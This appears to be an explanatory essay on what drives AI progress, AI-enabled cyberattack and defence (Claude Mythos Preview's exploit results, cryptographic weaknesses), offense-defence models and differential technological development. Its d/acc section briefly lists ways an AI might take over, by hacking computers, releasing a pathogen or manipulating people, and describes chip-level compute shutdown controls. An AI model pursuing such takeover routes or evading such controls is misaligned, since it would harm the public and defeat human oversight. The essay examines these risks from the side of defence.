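### Money, chips and electricity

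In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it had grown roughly sixfold. The capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in one year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*).

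AI chips alone cost tens of billions of dollars a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. The chips it tracks would draw more than 10 gigawatts of power, about twice New York City's average consumption. One data centre at New Carlisle, which serves the AI company Anthropic, has a capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts and cost about $35 billion. Epoch AI also found that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held around 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

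A richer world has more savings to invest in such projects and more customers to pay for the results. But the AI industry is growing far faster than any economy. Economic growth of 3% a year, with AI companies keeping a constant share of the economy, would explain only about a thirtieth of the growth in computing power, measured on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest came from companies and investors moving money into AI and from better chips. For example, the chip company Broadcom shipped about 65% more of its AI chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the total computing power it shipped doubled because the newer chips were more powerful.

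### Trained people and academic research

AI companies also need researchers and engineers, and better education increases the supply. This has a limited effect on the companies' costs, because they spend most of their money on computing power. If extra graduates reduced salaries by a tenth, total costs would fall by less than 5%. Costs may understate how much people matter, though. In Gan's model, a twentyfold increase in computing power speeds up research on AI capabilities by much less than twentyfold, so something other than chips also limits progress. A few exceptional researchers could matter more than their salaries suggest, but a programme that improves ordinary schools would take decades to produce them.

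Academic research takes even longer to contribute to AI. Nielsen points out that quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and modern molecular biology as well as nuclear weapons. Today's AI chips could not exist without quantum mechanics. But Clancy estimates that a discovery takes about 20 years to become a technology. If so, most of the academic physics funded now will reach chip factories in the 2040s, too late to speed up AI that arrives before then.

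Clancy left AI out of his calculation because companies drive most of its progress, while fundamental advances in the life sciences still come mostly from academic researchers. Reforming universities or research grants would therefore affect engineered pathogens much more directly than it would affect AI. But the two fields are becoming harder to separate. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that biologists now acknowledge using general language models almost as much as specialised AI tools. AI companies can therefore speed up biology even if a cautious donor declines to fund it.

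### What one grant or reform adds

Total world growth affects AI very differently from one grant. Suppose AI chip sales rise in proportion to the size of the world economy and otherwise keep growing 2.5-fold a year. The table shows how much sooner sales would reach any given level after a lasting increase in wealth.

| Lasting increase | Chip sales reach a given level sooner by |
|---|---|
| $100 million a year in world consumption | 49 seconds |
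| World economy 1% larger | 4 days |
| World economy twice as large | 9 months |

The first row uses the earlier figure that $100 million is about one dollar in every 700,000 of world consumption. A donor whose grants made the world $100 million richer every year would have done extremely well, but would have brought AI forward by less than a minute.

The assumption of proportional growth could be wrong in either direction. Investment in a new industry can rise and fall much more than the economy does. If a 1% larger economy raised AI investment by 5%, the four days would become about 19. But in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Sevilla (2026) found that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. While chips are in short supply, part of any extra investment only raises their price.

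The figures also don't describe growth over many decades. A world that had stayed as poor as it was in 1950 would probably have no advanced chip industry, so past growth made today's AI possible. Yudkowsky's argument for slower growth was about the whole economy over a long period, where it is more plausible, but it gives a donor little reason to avoid funding schools this year.

Reforms that remove a specific obstacle for AI companies can speed up AI more than a general rise in wealth. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States. If slow permits for power stations delayed American data centres by three months, a reform that removed the delay would bring most of the world's new AI capacity forward by up to three months. That is over 20 times the effect of making the whole world economy 1% larger. The reform might look like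 an ordinary improvement in government, and its supporters might want it in order to build hospitals and railways.

An increase in wealth may bring protective work forward by more than it does AI. AI chip sales are growing so quickly that a lasting 1% increase in resources brings them forward by only four days. With the same increase, a protective field whose budget grew by 5% a year would reach any given size about 74 days sooner. If general wealth reached both equally, it would therefore slightly narrow the gap between them. The advantage disappears if the field cannot use extra money, and 74 days would make little difference to a defence that would otherwise arrive twenty years after the hazard.

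An ordinary broad intervention adds very little to AI progress unless it removes an obstacle that AI companies face. Its effect on safety could still depend on AI, because capable AI changes how easily people can use any other resource for attack or defence.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose AI model. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, report that it could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and write programs to exploit them. Anthropic had not explicitly trained it to do this. The ability came with general improvements in writing code, reasoning and working independently, which also made the model much better at repairing flaws.

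The change was sudden. A month earlier, Anthropic had described its previous model, Opus 4.6, as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. In one test, researchers asked Opus 4.6 to attack an old version of Firefox using flaws that Mozilla had since fixed. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the test, Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks.

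In another test, the researchers ran both models on about a thousand open-source projects and graded, from one to five, the worst failure each model could cause. Opus 4.6 reached level three once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached level five, complete control of the program, on ten fully patched targets.

These are a company's results for its own product, but outside tests support them. The British government's AI Security Institute found the model a step up from earlier ones, at a time when models were already improving rapidly. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* compared scores on about fifteen tests and called the model a major advance in turning known flaws into attacks.

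Mythos Preview also reduced the skill an attacker needs. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working attack by morning. In the terms used earlier for engineered pathogens, a general improvement in AI greatly increased the number of people able to do harm, without any improvement in their education.

On the defensive side, the model found thousands of flaws it rated high or critical in severity. Some were decades old, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Professional reviewers checked 198 of its reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. But when Carlini and colleagues wrote, maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential flaws it had found. To avoid overwhelming the maintainers, people checked the most serious reports before sending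 them on, which took time.

Anthropic responded by limiting access to the model. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that roughly 50 organisations could use it, including Microsoft, Apple and other suppliers of critical software, which could search their own products for flaws first. The decision changed the order in which attackers and defenders gained the ability, even though Anthropic had not separated the model's ability to attack from its ability to defend.

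The head start was useful but short. By November 2026 Epoch AI had tested an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the model built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, using flaws whose repairs had not yet reached users. Exploiting known flaws is easier than finding unknown ones, so the model had not fully caught up with Mythos Preview. But the result shows that even after a defender finds a flaw and writes the repair, an attacker can still exploit it before people install the repair.

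In August, OpenAI, Anthropic and others signed a public letter asking for faster action on cyber defence. They said defenders have a "window" in which to fix weaknesses that have accumulated for years. They also expected more AI attacks, and more complicated ones, within months (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve*, 2026).

### Weaknesses in cryptography

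The flaws described so far were mistakes people made when writing programs. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described flaws in the mathematics that programs rely on to keep data private.

The main result was a much better attack on HAWK, a method for digital signatures, which let a browser check that a website is genuine. HAWK's designers, including researchers at Leiden University, had built it to withstand future quantum computers. It was a candidate for an American standard and had survived two years of expert review. Mythos Preview, working with one Anthropic researcher who was not a specialist in this kind of cryptography, found the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), from Leiden University, describes the finding.

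The attack halved HAWK's effective key length. Breaking a key in the smallest version would take about 2³⁸ steps instead of 2⁶⁴, or 67 million times fewer. Larger versions remained impractical to break, and nobody was yet using HAWK to protect real systems. Its designers could have restored its strength by doubling its key size, but that would have removed much of its appeal. Anthropic told the designers about the attack in June, gave advance copies to the American government and industry partners, and published the full method in July.

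People found the flaw before anyone depended on the method, which is how cryptographers hope such research will go. In a second result, Mythos Preview took a week to find a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct. Anthropic expects human checking to become the bottleneck in cryptography, as it already has in repairing software.

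The next findings affected methods already in use. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the American government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They withheld their techniques, the names of the affected methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new American standards designed to resist quantum computers.

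Two days earlier, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had confirmed that a discovery affecting encryption methods in current use was new and valid. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the centre had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. The centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it.

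Secrecy prevents most defenders from examining the weaknesses or judging how urgent they are. But defenders can still respond, because replacement standards based on different mathematics already exist. Whitehouse said that such methods already protected about 70% of British internet traffic. Cryptographers developed them because they feared quantum computers, but the methods also help against this different threat.

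The response also shows that alarm can speed up slow protective work. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to take several more years to replace the cryptography in their systems, and now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. But large AI companies can probably move faster than most organisations, and the British agency kept its 2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems. If the weaknesses affect encryption, changing methods will not protect messages that someone has already copied and stored.

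### How the balance changes as both sides invest more

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that when attackers and defenders gain equally in ability, which side benefits more can change as the gain grows. In their models of software flaws and ground invasions, extra investment by both sides helps the attacker at first, then the defender as investment keeps growing.

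In the software model, a program contains N flaws. Attackers find A of them and defenders find D, each searching at random. A flaw is useful to attackers only if defenders have not found it too, so the expected number of useful flaws is

A × (1 − D/N).

If the program has 100 flaws and each side finds 10, defenders will probably have found one of the attackers' ten, leaving nine that attackers can use. If each side finds 50, attackers can use 25. If each side finds 90, they can use nine, and if both find all 100, they can use none. Attackers gain as both sides improve equally until each finds half the flaws, and lose after that.

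The same thing happens with an army defending a border. When both armies are small, the attacker can concentrate its forces at a gap. When both are very large, the defender can fill every gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern:

- A defender who fully covers one point of attack can stop an attack there.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point.
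- At lower levels of investment, the attacker can find points that the defender has left weak.
- The attack as a whole succeeds only if it succeeds at one or more points.

Missile defence probably fails the second condition. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 90% chance of success. On average, an attack with 10 missiles scores one hit and an attack with 100 scores ten, even though the ship fires ten times as many interceptors. The ship also cannot surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors, because they would get in each other's way.

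Garfinkel and Dafoe mention economic growth as one way investment on both sides can rise. A broad intervention can therefore shift the balance between attack and defence even if it raises both sides' investment by the same proportion. This is another reason to doubt Bostrom's description of such gains as neutral.

### Whether software fits the model

Before 2026, people had probably found only a small part of the serious flaws in common software. Otherwise, it would be hard to explain how a model could find thousands more, some of them decades old. On Garfinkel and Dafoe's account, equal gains for attackers and defenders help attackers at this stage. But AI could move software through this stage quickly, and Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more in the end. They compare AI to fuzzers, programs that feed random input to software until it fails. People once worried that fuzzers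 would mostly help attackers, but defenders now rely on them.

However, the model treats a flaw as harmless once defenders have found it. In reality, somebody also has to repair it. If defenders repair only a fraction f of the flaws they find, and each side finds x flaws, attackers are left with

x × (1 − f × x/N).

The table applies this to a program with 100 flaws.

| Flaws found by each side | Useful to attackers if defenders repair all they find | If they repair half | If they repair 1% |
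|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.5 | 10 |
| 50 | 25 | 37.5 | 49.8 |
| 75 | 19 | 47 | 74 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 | 99 |

Better tools eventually favour defenders only if defenders repair more than half of what they find. Otherwise, the tools keep helping attackers however much they improve. The repair rate of under 1% for Mythos Preview came from the first weeks of a long process, so it does not predict the final share. But it means that repair speed matters at least as much as search power.

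Many organisations may never reach the later stage. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result depends on companies investing in defence. A large software company can use AI to search its own code for flaws, but a small hospital may run old programs that nobody updates. The hospital's defences then stay the same while attackers improve.

Another model suggests that the order could be reversed. In *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), defenders can begin with an advantage that shrinks as they invest more in AI, because the more they depend on it, the more attackers gain from weakening it. Neither model includes measurements that would show which effect is larger. Counting flaws also leaves out the size of the damage, and one weakness in the cryptography that protects the internet could do more harm than a thousand minor errors. *The Impact of AI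 on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists the size of the damage as another meaning of the balance.

HAWK fits Garfinkel and Dafoe's optimistic stage well, since its designers could respond before anyone had anything to repair. The December findings are harder to place. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that defenders do better if both sides tend to find the same flaws, because the flaws defenders find are then more likely to be ones attackers would have used. Two companies found weaknesses separately, within months of each other, which hints that AI models may search in similar ways, though the companies do not say in their statement whether the weaknesses were the same. If they were, defenders chose the right ones to fix, but a rival laboratory with a similar model will probably find them soon.

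### What cybersecurity does not show about biology

Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens to future work, and there are good reasons to doubt that biology follows the same pattern. A software company can write one repair and send it to millions of computers overnight. Whitehouse could tell people whose devices update automatically that they would get the new cryptography without doing anything. Nobody can update the human immune system this way. A pathogen can spread by itself, but a new vaccine needs trials, factories and people to deliver it.

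The second of the four conditions is especially doubtful. Defenders can hope to find most of the flaws in a program because their number is limited, but there are too many possible pathogens to prepare a separate vaccine or drug for each. The first condition may also fail, because even a good vaccine does not protect everyone who receives it.

Better AI in defenders' hands may not be enough to make up for this. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that even a very capable model of proteins might not easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a somewhat weaker one. Defenders with the better model can find and fix a software flaw, but they might completely understand a biological threat and still have no treatment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology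 and that AI may increase it. A single study is weak evidence, and the report says that many questions about the balance between attack and defence remain open.

Defenders can also learn about threats more safely in software than in biology. Anthropic's researchers tested attacks on isolated computers, where a tool could immediately confirm whether a flaw was real. Biologists cannot confirm that a new pathogen is dangerous without making it or something close to it, and an accident with it could start the outbreak they wanted to prevent.

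Some of these differences matter less for defences that work against many pathogens at once, much as the new cryptographic standards protect against weaknesses that most defenders have never seen. Nielsen suggests one such defence, making buildings safer against airborne disease. He cites Carl Shulman's observation that high-security laboratory space costs within a small multiple of ordinary property in San Francisco, both very roughly $1,000 a square foot. The comparison suggests that a rich society could afford to protect its buildings if outbreaks became bad enough, though people would still have to install the equipment one building at a time.

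## Developing protective technologies before dangerous ones

Differential technological development means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, so that the protections are ready first. For example, equipment that cleans indoor air would do the most good if people installed it before an engineered pandemic began. Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, finds what may be the earliest example of this approach in ancient China. Followers of the philosopher Mo Zi tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbours. They also developed defensive warfare and taught it to cities under attack, hoping to make aggression impractical.

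This approach competes with broad interventions for the same money. A donor who can speed up a particular defence may have little reason to speed up everything else too.

### Why the order can change even if everything arrives

Bostrom suggests that unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. He calls this the technology completion conjecture. For example, Charles Babbage envisioned a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and engineers had built most of it by 1991.

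The history of bans gives the conjecture some support. Sandberg reviews many attempts to suppress technologies and concludes that none succeeded completely. Bans worked best when a technology needed large, expensive and visible facilities, as nuclear weapons do, or when hardly anyone wanted it, as with human cloning. They tended to fail against things that people could make or copy cheaply, such as the encryption software whose spread the American government tried to limit in the 1990s.

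But the conjecture does not specify when each technology will be developed. Many technologies develop slowly and independently of each other, and some receive no investment until long after people know they are possible. Sandberg sees no strong reason why long sea voyages had to come before vaccines. If vaccines had come first, they could have prevented massive pandemics in the Americas.

Nielsen argues that the number of possible designs grows so quickly that people will never invent most of them, however long they explore. If so, humanity might avoid some dangerous technologies altogether. But a simple "recipe for ruin" would be harder to avoid, since many people could stumble on it.

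Bostrom applied the idea to AI in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he considered how its timing relative to other technologies might affect the risk. The order can matter even if all the technologies eventually arrive. Suppose, using invented numbers, that advanced AI and self-replicating nanotechnology will both arrive, that each carries a 10% chance of catastrophe when it does, and that a safe AI would remove the danger from nanotechnology. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both risks, and the total risk is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. If AI comes first, the total is 10%.

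The advantage disappears if developing AI first means rushing it. If safety researchers had so little time that the risk from AI rose from 10% to 25%, it would be safer to let nanotechnology come first and take longer over AI. Sandberg reports that AI safety researchers still disagree about the argument for developing AI cautiously but quickly.

### Bringing only the defence forward

In the earlier example, a dangerous technology is due in year 20 and the defence against it in year 25, with a 1% chance of catastrophe in each year between. If work on both speeds up by the same proportion, the defence always arrives second. Doubling the speed moves the dates to years 10 and 12.5. Even a fivefold speed-up, which moves them to years 4 and 5, leaves people exposed for a year.

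Bringing only the defence forward by six years closes the gap. It then arrives in year 19, which leaves a year to install it. Work on the defence would have to go about 32% faster, a far smaller change than making the whole world five times as fast.

Research on a defence may also help people build the dangerous technology. The table covers the case where the defence still arrives in year 19 but the same research also makes the hazard arrive earlier.

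| Hazard comes forward by | Hazard arrives | Exposed years | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | Year 20 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 years | Year 18 | 1 | 1.0% |
| 4 years | Year 16 | 3 | 3.0% |
| 6 years | Year 14 | 5 | 4.9% |
| 8 years | Year 12 | 7 | 6.8% |

The original risk was 4.9%, so the research reduces risk unless it brings the hazard forward by at least as much as it brings the defence forward. Protective work can therefore be worthwhile even if it has some dangerous side effects.

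Trammell and Aschenbrenner, who make the best case for uniform acceleration, accept that a selective approach may well be better. For example, they think that supporting vaccine technologies while discouraging technologies that help people engineer pathogens could lower pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research.

By their figures, the ten-year leap described earlier lowers cumulative risk by about 0.011, from 0.431. Protective technologies that permanently lowered the hazard rate by 2.6% would do the same without advancing the whole world by a decade. The $400 billion programme that Shulman and Thornley proposed would reduce risk by about twice that proportion, though they estimated its effect for only one decade.

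### Safety, defensive and substitute technologies

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned Bostrom's idea into a principle for governments and research funders. Sandberg was one of the authors, and a peer-reviewed version followed as *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024). They took climate policy as their model, because governments have deliberately advanced low-emission technologies to limit the harm from fossil fuels. Sandbrink and colleagues describe three classes of technology that reduce risk:

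- **Safety technologies** modify the dangerous technology itself. Equipment that captures carbon dioxide at a coal power station is an example.
- **Defensive technologies** reduce the danger without modifying its source, as a vaccine does against a pathogen.
- **Substitute technologies** provide similar benefits with less risk, as solar power does in place of coal.

Safety technologies, substitutes and defences differ in whose cooperation they need. A safety technology works only if the people who control the dangerous technology use it properly. In the 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with locks that required a code. Sandberg notes that the armed forces resented the locks, took many years to adopt them fully, and may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros. A substitute works if people prefer it, so it is useless against someone who wants to cause harm. A terrorist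 planning a pandemic has no interest in a safer way to deliver gene therapy. Defences don't need the attacker's cooperation, so they matter most where the danger comes from malice.

Solar power is good evidence that deliberate effort can change the order in which technologies arrive. The price of a solar module has fallen by about 20% each time the total number shipped has doubled. At that rate, ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold increase, would cut the price by 89%. Early buyers pay high prices, but their purchases make modules cheaper for later buyers, so an early subsidy can bring forward the date when solar power undercuts coal. Protective technologies may be harder to advance this way, because people buy electricity every day but may not want to pay for protection from an engineered pandemic until one has begun.

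Sandberg's clearest example outside energy is encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Cryptographers saw the threat long before anyone had built a powerful enough machine. The new methods directly replace the vulnerable ones, and the work succeeded partly because cryptographers knew exactly which ones those were.

Some threats are harder to foresee than others. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that do not reflect radar. Officials told him the work had no significant military value, and censors let him publish it. American engineers later used his book to help design a stealth bomber. A danger is easier to predict when it follows from a technology's defining feature. Physicists could tell that nuclear weapons would be more destructive than ordinary bombs because nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones.

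Sandberg expects differential development to work best when a protective technology acts directly on the problem, builds on something that already exists, and has received little attention. Early research in a neglected field often produces large gains, so extra funding makes more difference there. He expects the approach to work less well for general-purpose technologies, because their effects are varied and hard to predict.

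He also thinks speeding up protective technologies has an advantage over suppressing dangerous ones when many people decide independently. A protective project may need only one funder, while suppression fails if anyone makes the wrong decision. If ten laboratories each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous experiment worthwhile, there is a 65% chance that at least one goes ahead. If ten funders each have a 30% chance of recognising a good protective project, there is a 97% chance that at least one supports it. The advantage is smaller for expensive defences such as cleaner air in every building, because one funder can start the work but can't complete it alone.

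### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a similar approach in an essay in late 2023. The essay led to an interview with 80,000 Hours, which mentioned def/acc, a programme at the company-builder Entrepreneur First. In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin restates his approach as "decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". Technologies that fit this approach should make defence easier relative to attack without giving more power to a central authority.

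Buterin explains the criteria by considering what happens without each one. People who spread powerful technology widely but ignore defence leave everyone exposed to attack, until a catastrophe happens or someone takes permanent control by offering protection. People who want defence under central control may find that the centre is itself dangerous. He mentions the possibility that government-funded research caused the covid-19 pandemic. People who try to slow technology down lose its benefits and give an advantage to whoever secretly continues developing it.

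Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042. Wastewater monitoring and social media analysis have stopped earlier outbreaks, and most buildings already filter their air. People update their pocket air testers to detect the new virus, and medical centres everywhere can soon make a vaccine from published instructions. Only about 60% of people follow the advice to wear a mask when a tester detects the virus and stay home if infected, but the outbreak still ends within two months.

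Partial defences can together shrink an outbreak because their effects multiply. Suppose each infected person would infect three others. If filters halve that number to 1.5, and 60% of infected people then stay at home before infecting anyone, the average falls to 0.6 and the outbreak shrinks. With either measure alone the outbreak would still grow, since filters would leave the average at 1.5 and staying at home would leave it at 1.2.

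In January 2025, Buterin cited progress on open-source vaccines, growing recognition that clean indoor air matters, and a first conference that brought people from these fields together. These examples show that people are working on the right kinds of project, but he does not estimate how much the projects have reduced risk.

His list of promising technologies now also includes some that are not clearly defensive. He supports brain–computer interfaces, partly because they might let people work more closely with AI and keep control of it. Nielsen thinks these devices could speed up a technology race and so worsen the danger. Like better education, they would raise general capability, so the same worry applies to them.

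Buterin says the most compelling criticism came from people concerned about AI safety. They argue that if human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence another three, there is no time to build all these defences, so people must also slow down the dangerous work. The first of his two answers is legal liability for the harm AI causes, which could extend to the owners of any equipment an AI takes over. A hospital or power company would then have a strong reason to secure its computers.

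The second is the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. He would support this only if liability seemed too weak. Large AI chips could contain a component that stops them unless three international bodies all approve their continued use each week. If AI computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, a 90% cut would return it to its level two and a half years earlier, and a 99% cut to its level five years earlier.

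Buterin accepts that both answers are temporary, since he expects that anything possible on a supercomputer today will probably be possible on a laptop in five years. The answers are meant to allow time to build defences against the ways an AI might take over, such as by hacking computers, releasing a pathogen or manipulating people. He thinks a year of "wartime mode" could easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work. That seems optimistic because extra computing power speeds up safety research so little in Gan's model, though a wartime effort would also bring in more people and money.

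### Whether people can separate useful from harmful technology

In a passage that Clancy quotes, von Neumann wrote of useful and harmful techniques that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs." He based this on governments' attempts to keep military science apart from open science, which succeeded for perhaps half a decade at a time. He expected any division of a field into useful and harmful subjects to disappear within a decade, and thought only an end to all technological progress would reliably stop the harmful part.

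Clancy replies that several years of separation could be very valuable if AI is about to transform the world. The year-20 example supports him, because a five-year separation would cover the whole gap between the hazard and the defence. Von Neumann's estimate is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to keep a dangerous technology away from people forever, but differential development needs only enough time to put the defence in place. Five years may not be enough if that takes decades, as it did with fire safety.

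Nielsen's deeper reason for doubt is his view that any sufficiently deep understanding of the world is dual-use, meaning that people can use it for good or harm. Knowing how a virus evades the immune system can help a biologist design a gene therapy that reaches its target before the body destroys it, but it could also help someone design a more dangerous pathogen. He says that whether deeper understanding tends to do more good than harm is an empirical question about our universe.

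Nielsen illustrates the problem with Evo 2, the Arc Institute's AI model of DNA. Its developers trained it on sequences from about 128,000 genomes but left out viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. As a result, the model was very poor at generating viruses that infect people. But anyone can download it and train it further on the missing viruses, and companies developing gene therapies have a commercial reason to do so. He also cites a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, which retrained an open language model for only a few hundred dollars to give far more help with making pandemic agents.

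Sandbrink and colleagues would call this a failure of a safety technology, because it relied on nobody undoing the modification to the dangerous technology. Nielsen compares such restrictions to making matches that cannot start fires. He wants protection against engineered pathogens that resembles the fire precautions described earlier, so his argument is a reason to prefer some kinds of protective work over others, not to give up on protective work.

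Defences also differ in how much they reveal to an attacker. Designing a better air filter teaches almost nothing that would help someone make a virus, while developing a vaccine against every virus in a family requires studying how those viruses escape immunity, which could also help a weapons maker. The vaccine may still be worth developing, but it is more likely than the filter to make the hazard arrive sooner, as in the lower rows of the table above.

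### When AI safety research speeds up AI

AI safety research raises the same difficulty, because a company can often use a safer AI more widely. One of its most important methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare an AI model's answers and choose the better one. Developers train a second model on these choices to predict which answers people will prefer, then adjust the first model to give answers that the second rates highly.

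Nielsen argues that the market supplies some kinds of AI safety. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot named Tay, which quickly learned from users to repeat racial slurs and deny the Holocaust. He argues that this public failure gave AI companies a reason to develop ways of controlling what their models say. Training with human feedback made models less offensive, but it also made them do what customers wanted. He thinks this kind of work speeds up AI development, and therefore the discovery of dangerous capabilities that controls on one company's model can't contain.

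Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the method, assessed its effects in a 2023 essay that Nielsen calls "thoughtful but unconvincing". The dispute is largely about how much the method reduced the danger from later AI and how much sooner it made that AI arrive.

Gan's baseline assumption is that a month of safety research removes 8.3% of all later hazard. If a safety method brings powerful AI forward by some months, researchers lose those months of work, so to break even the method has to remove at least as much hazard as that work would have. The table also shows the result if safety research is only a quarter as productive.

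| Powerful AI arrives sooner by | Reduction in hazard needed to break even | The same, if research is a quarter as productive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 8% | 2% |
| 3 months | 23% | 6% |
| 6 months | 41% | 12% |
| 12 months | 65% | 23% |

People who think safety research is highly productive therefore have more reason to worry about safety methods that speed up AI, because each lost month means more lost progress on safety. Someone who expects little from further research should accept a modest improvement now. This calculation omits any safety research that a method makes possible, which would be a reason to favour the method. Nobody has measured how many months human feedback saved AI companies.

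Researchers also need a way to tell whether safety is advancing faster than capability. They often use benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models. In 2024 Richard Ren and his co-authors pointed out that scores on some safety benchmarks track general capability. Suppose models' scores on a truthfulness test rise from 60% to 80% in a year, but their greater knowledge alone would have raised the scores to 78%. Only two of the 20 points come from anything specific to safety. A donor who rewarded the highest score could therefore be paying for a more capable model.

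A score that rises with capability can still measure something valuable, since an AI that makes fewer mistakes will cause fewer accidents. But AI companies will pursue that improvement anyway because customers want it. To find out whether a safety method has improved safety relative to capability, researchers would have to compare similarly capable models with and without it, and also check whether it made AI easier to sell.

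Some protections against AI avoid the problem because they do not improve AI. Sandberg recommends research on better screening of synthetic DNA orders, so that companies can recognise dangerous sequences that are not on any existing list. Such screening would make engineered pathogens harder to obtain, whether a person or an AI designed them.

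## Broad interventions that might favour protection

Better screening of DNA orders protects people from engineered pathogens, but not from nuclear war or unforeseen dangers. Donors who worry about unforeseen dangers may prefer something broader, provided that it increases protection more than danger. Several writers have looked for such interventions outside technology, in how people reason, cooperate and decide what matters.

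### Wisdom before power

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who worked on AI risk, proposed "differential intellectual progress", which means prioritising intellectual progress that reduces risk over progress that increases it. The idea covers philosophy and social science as well as technology. Brian Tomasik, whose main concern is preventing suffering, argues in *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2013) that society should grow wiser before it grows more powerful. He expects progress in the social sciences to be good overall and suspects that faster technology is harmful on average, with many exceptions.

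Tomasik imagines people in the Middle Ages developing technology so quickly that they were about to build advanced AI. Their beliefs and institutions would have improved quickly too, but he thinks they would have made worse decisions than people today because they would have missed centuries of further learning.

He accepts that richer societies tend to be more peaceful and reflective, but this does not make faster growth safer. Safety depends on how wise people are when they reach a dangerous level of technology. Suppose that each decade of experience adds one unit of wisdom, and that each decade's worth of technological progress at normal speed adds another by making people richer and better informed. If advanced AI is four decades away at normal speed, people will have gained eight units when it arrives. At double speed it arrives in two decades, and they will have gained only six. They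 gain wisdom faster in the second case, at three units a decade instead of two, but they are less prepared for AI when it arrives.

Faster growth could still be safer if it made societies wiser at each level of technology, for example by giving countries more to gain from trade than from conflict. Tomasik mentions this possibility but does not measure it.

Paul Christiano, who defended economic growth against Yudkowsky, nevertheless thinks the balance between helpful and harmful progress matters about ten times as much as its overall speed. He finds past improvements in life a convincing argument for progress over the next century or so, but not over the distant future, because progress has to stop eventually. The economist Robin Hanson calculated that if growth continued at a hundredth of its present rate for a hundredth of the sun's remaining lifetime, each atom in the galaxy would have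 to be worth about 10¹⁴⁰ times as much as the whole of modern society. Once progress reaches its limit, people's lives will be equally good regardless of how quickly it got there.

Natural threats are an exception, because they arise regardless of technological progress. Christiano put the combined chance of natural disasters and contact with aliens permanently changing humanity's future at less than 0.01% a year, so even a century's head start would avoid a risk of less than 1%. Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, also expect growth on Earth to reach a plateau, but they note another exception. The number of galaxies that people could ever reach falls every year as the universe expands, so settling space sooner could permanently raise the plateau.

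Beckstead was more favourable to progress in general. The charity evaluator GiveWell, where he worked, had already argued in *Empowerment and catastrophic risk* that faster development improves humanity's odds of an extremely bright future. In GiveWell's *Differential technological development* (2015), he still presumed that development is good but asked whether some fields, beginning with AI, might be exceptions.

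Beckstead used a survey of participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk. The median participant put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19%, including 5 percentage points from AI. He spread the other 14 points evenly over the 85 years from 2015 and assumed that safe advanced AI would end those risks. On these assumptions, if AI arrives a year sooner, other risk falls by about 0.165 percentage points, but people also have one less year to prepare for AI.

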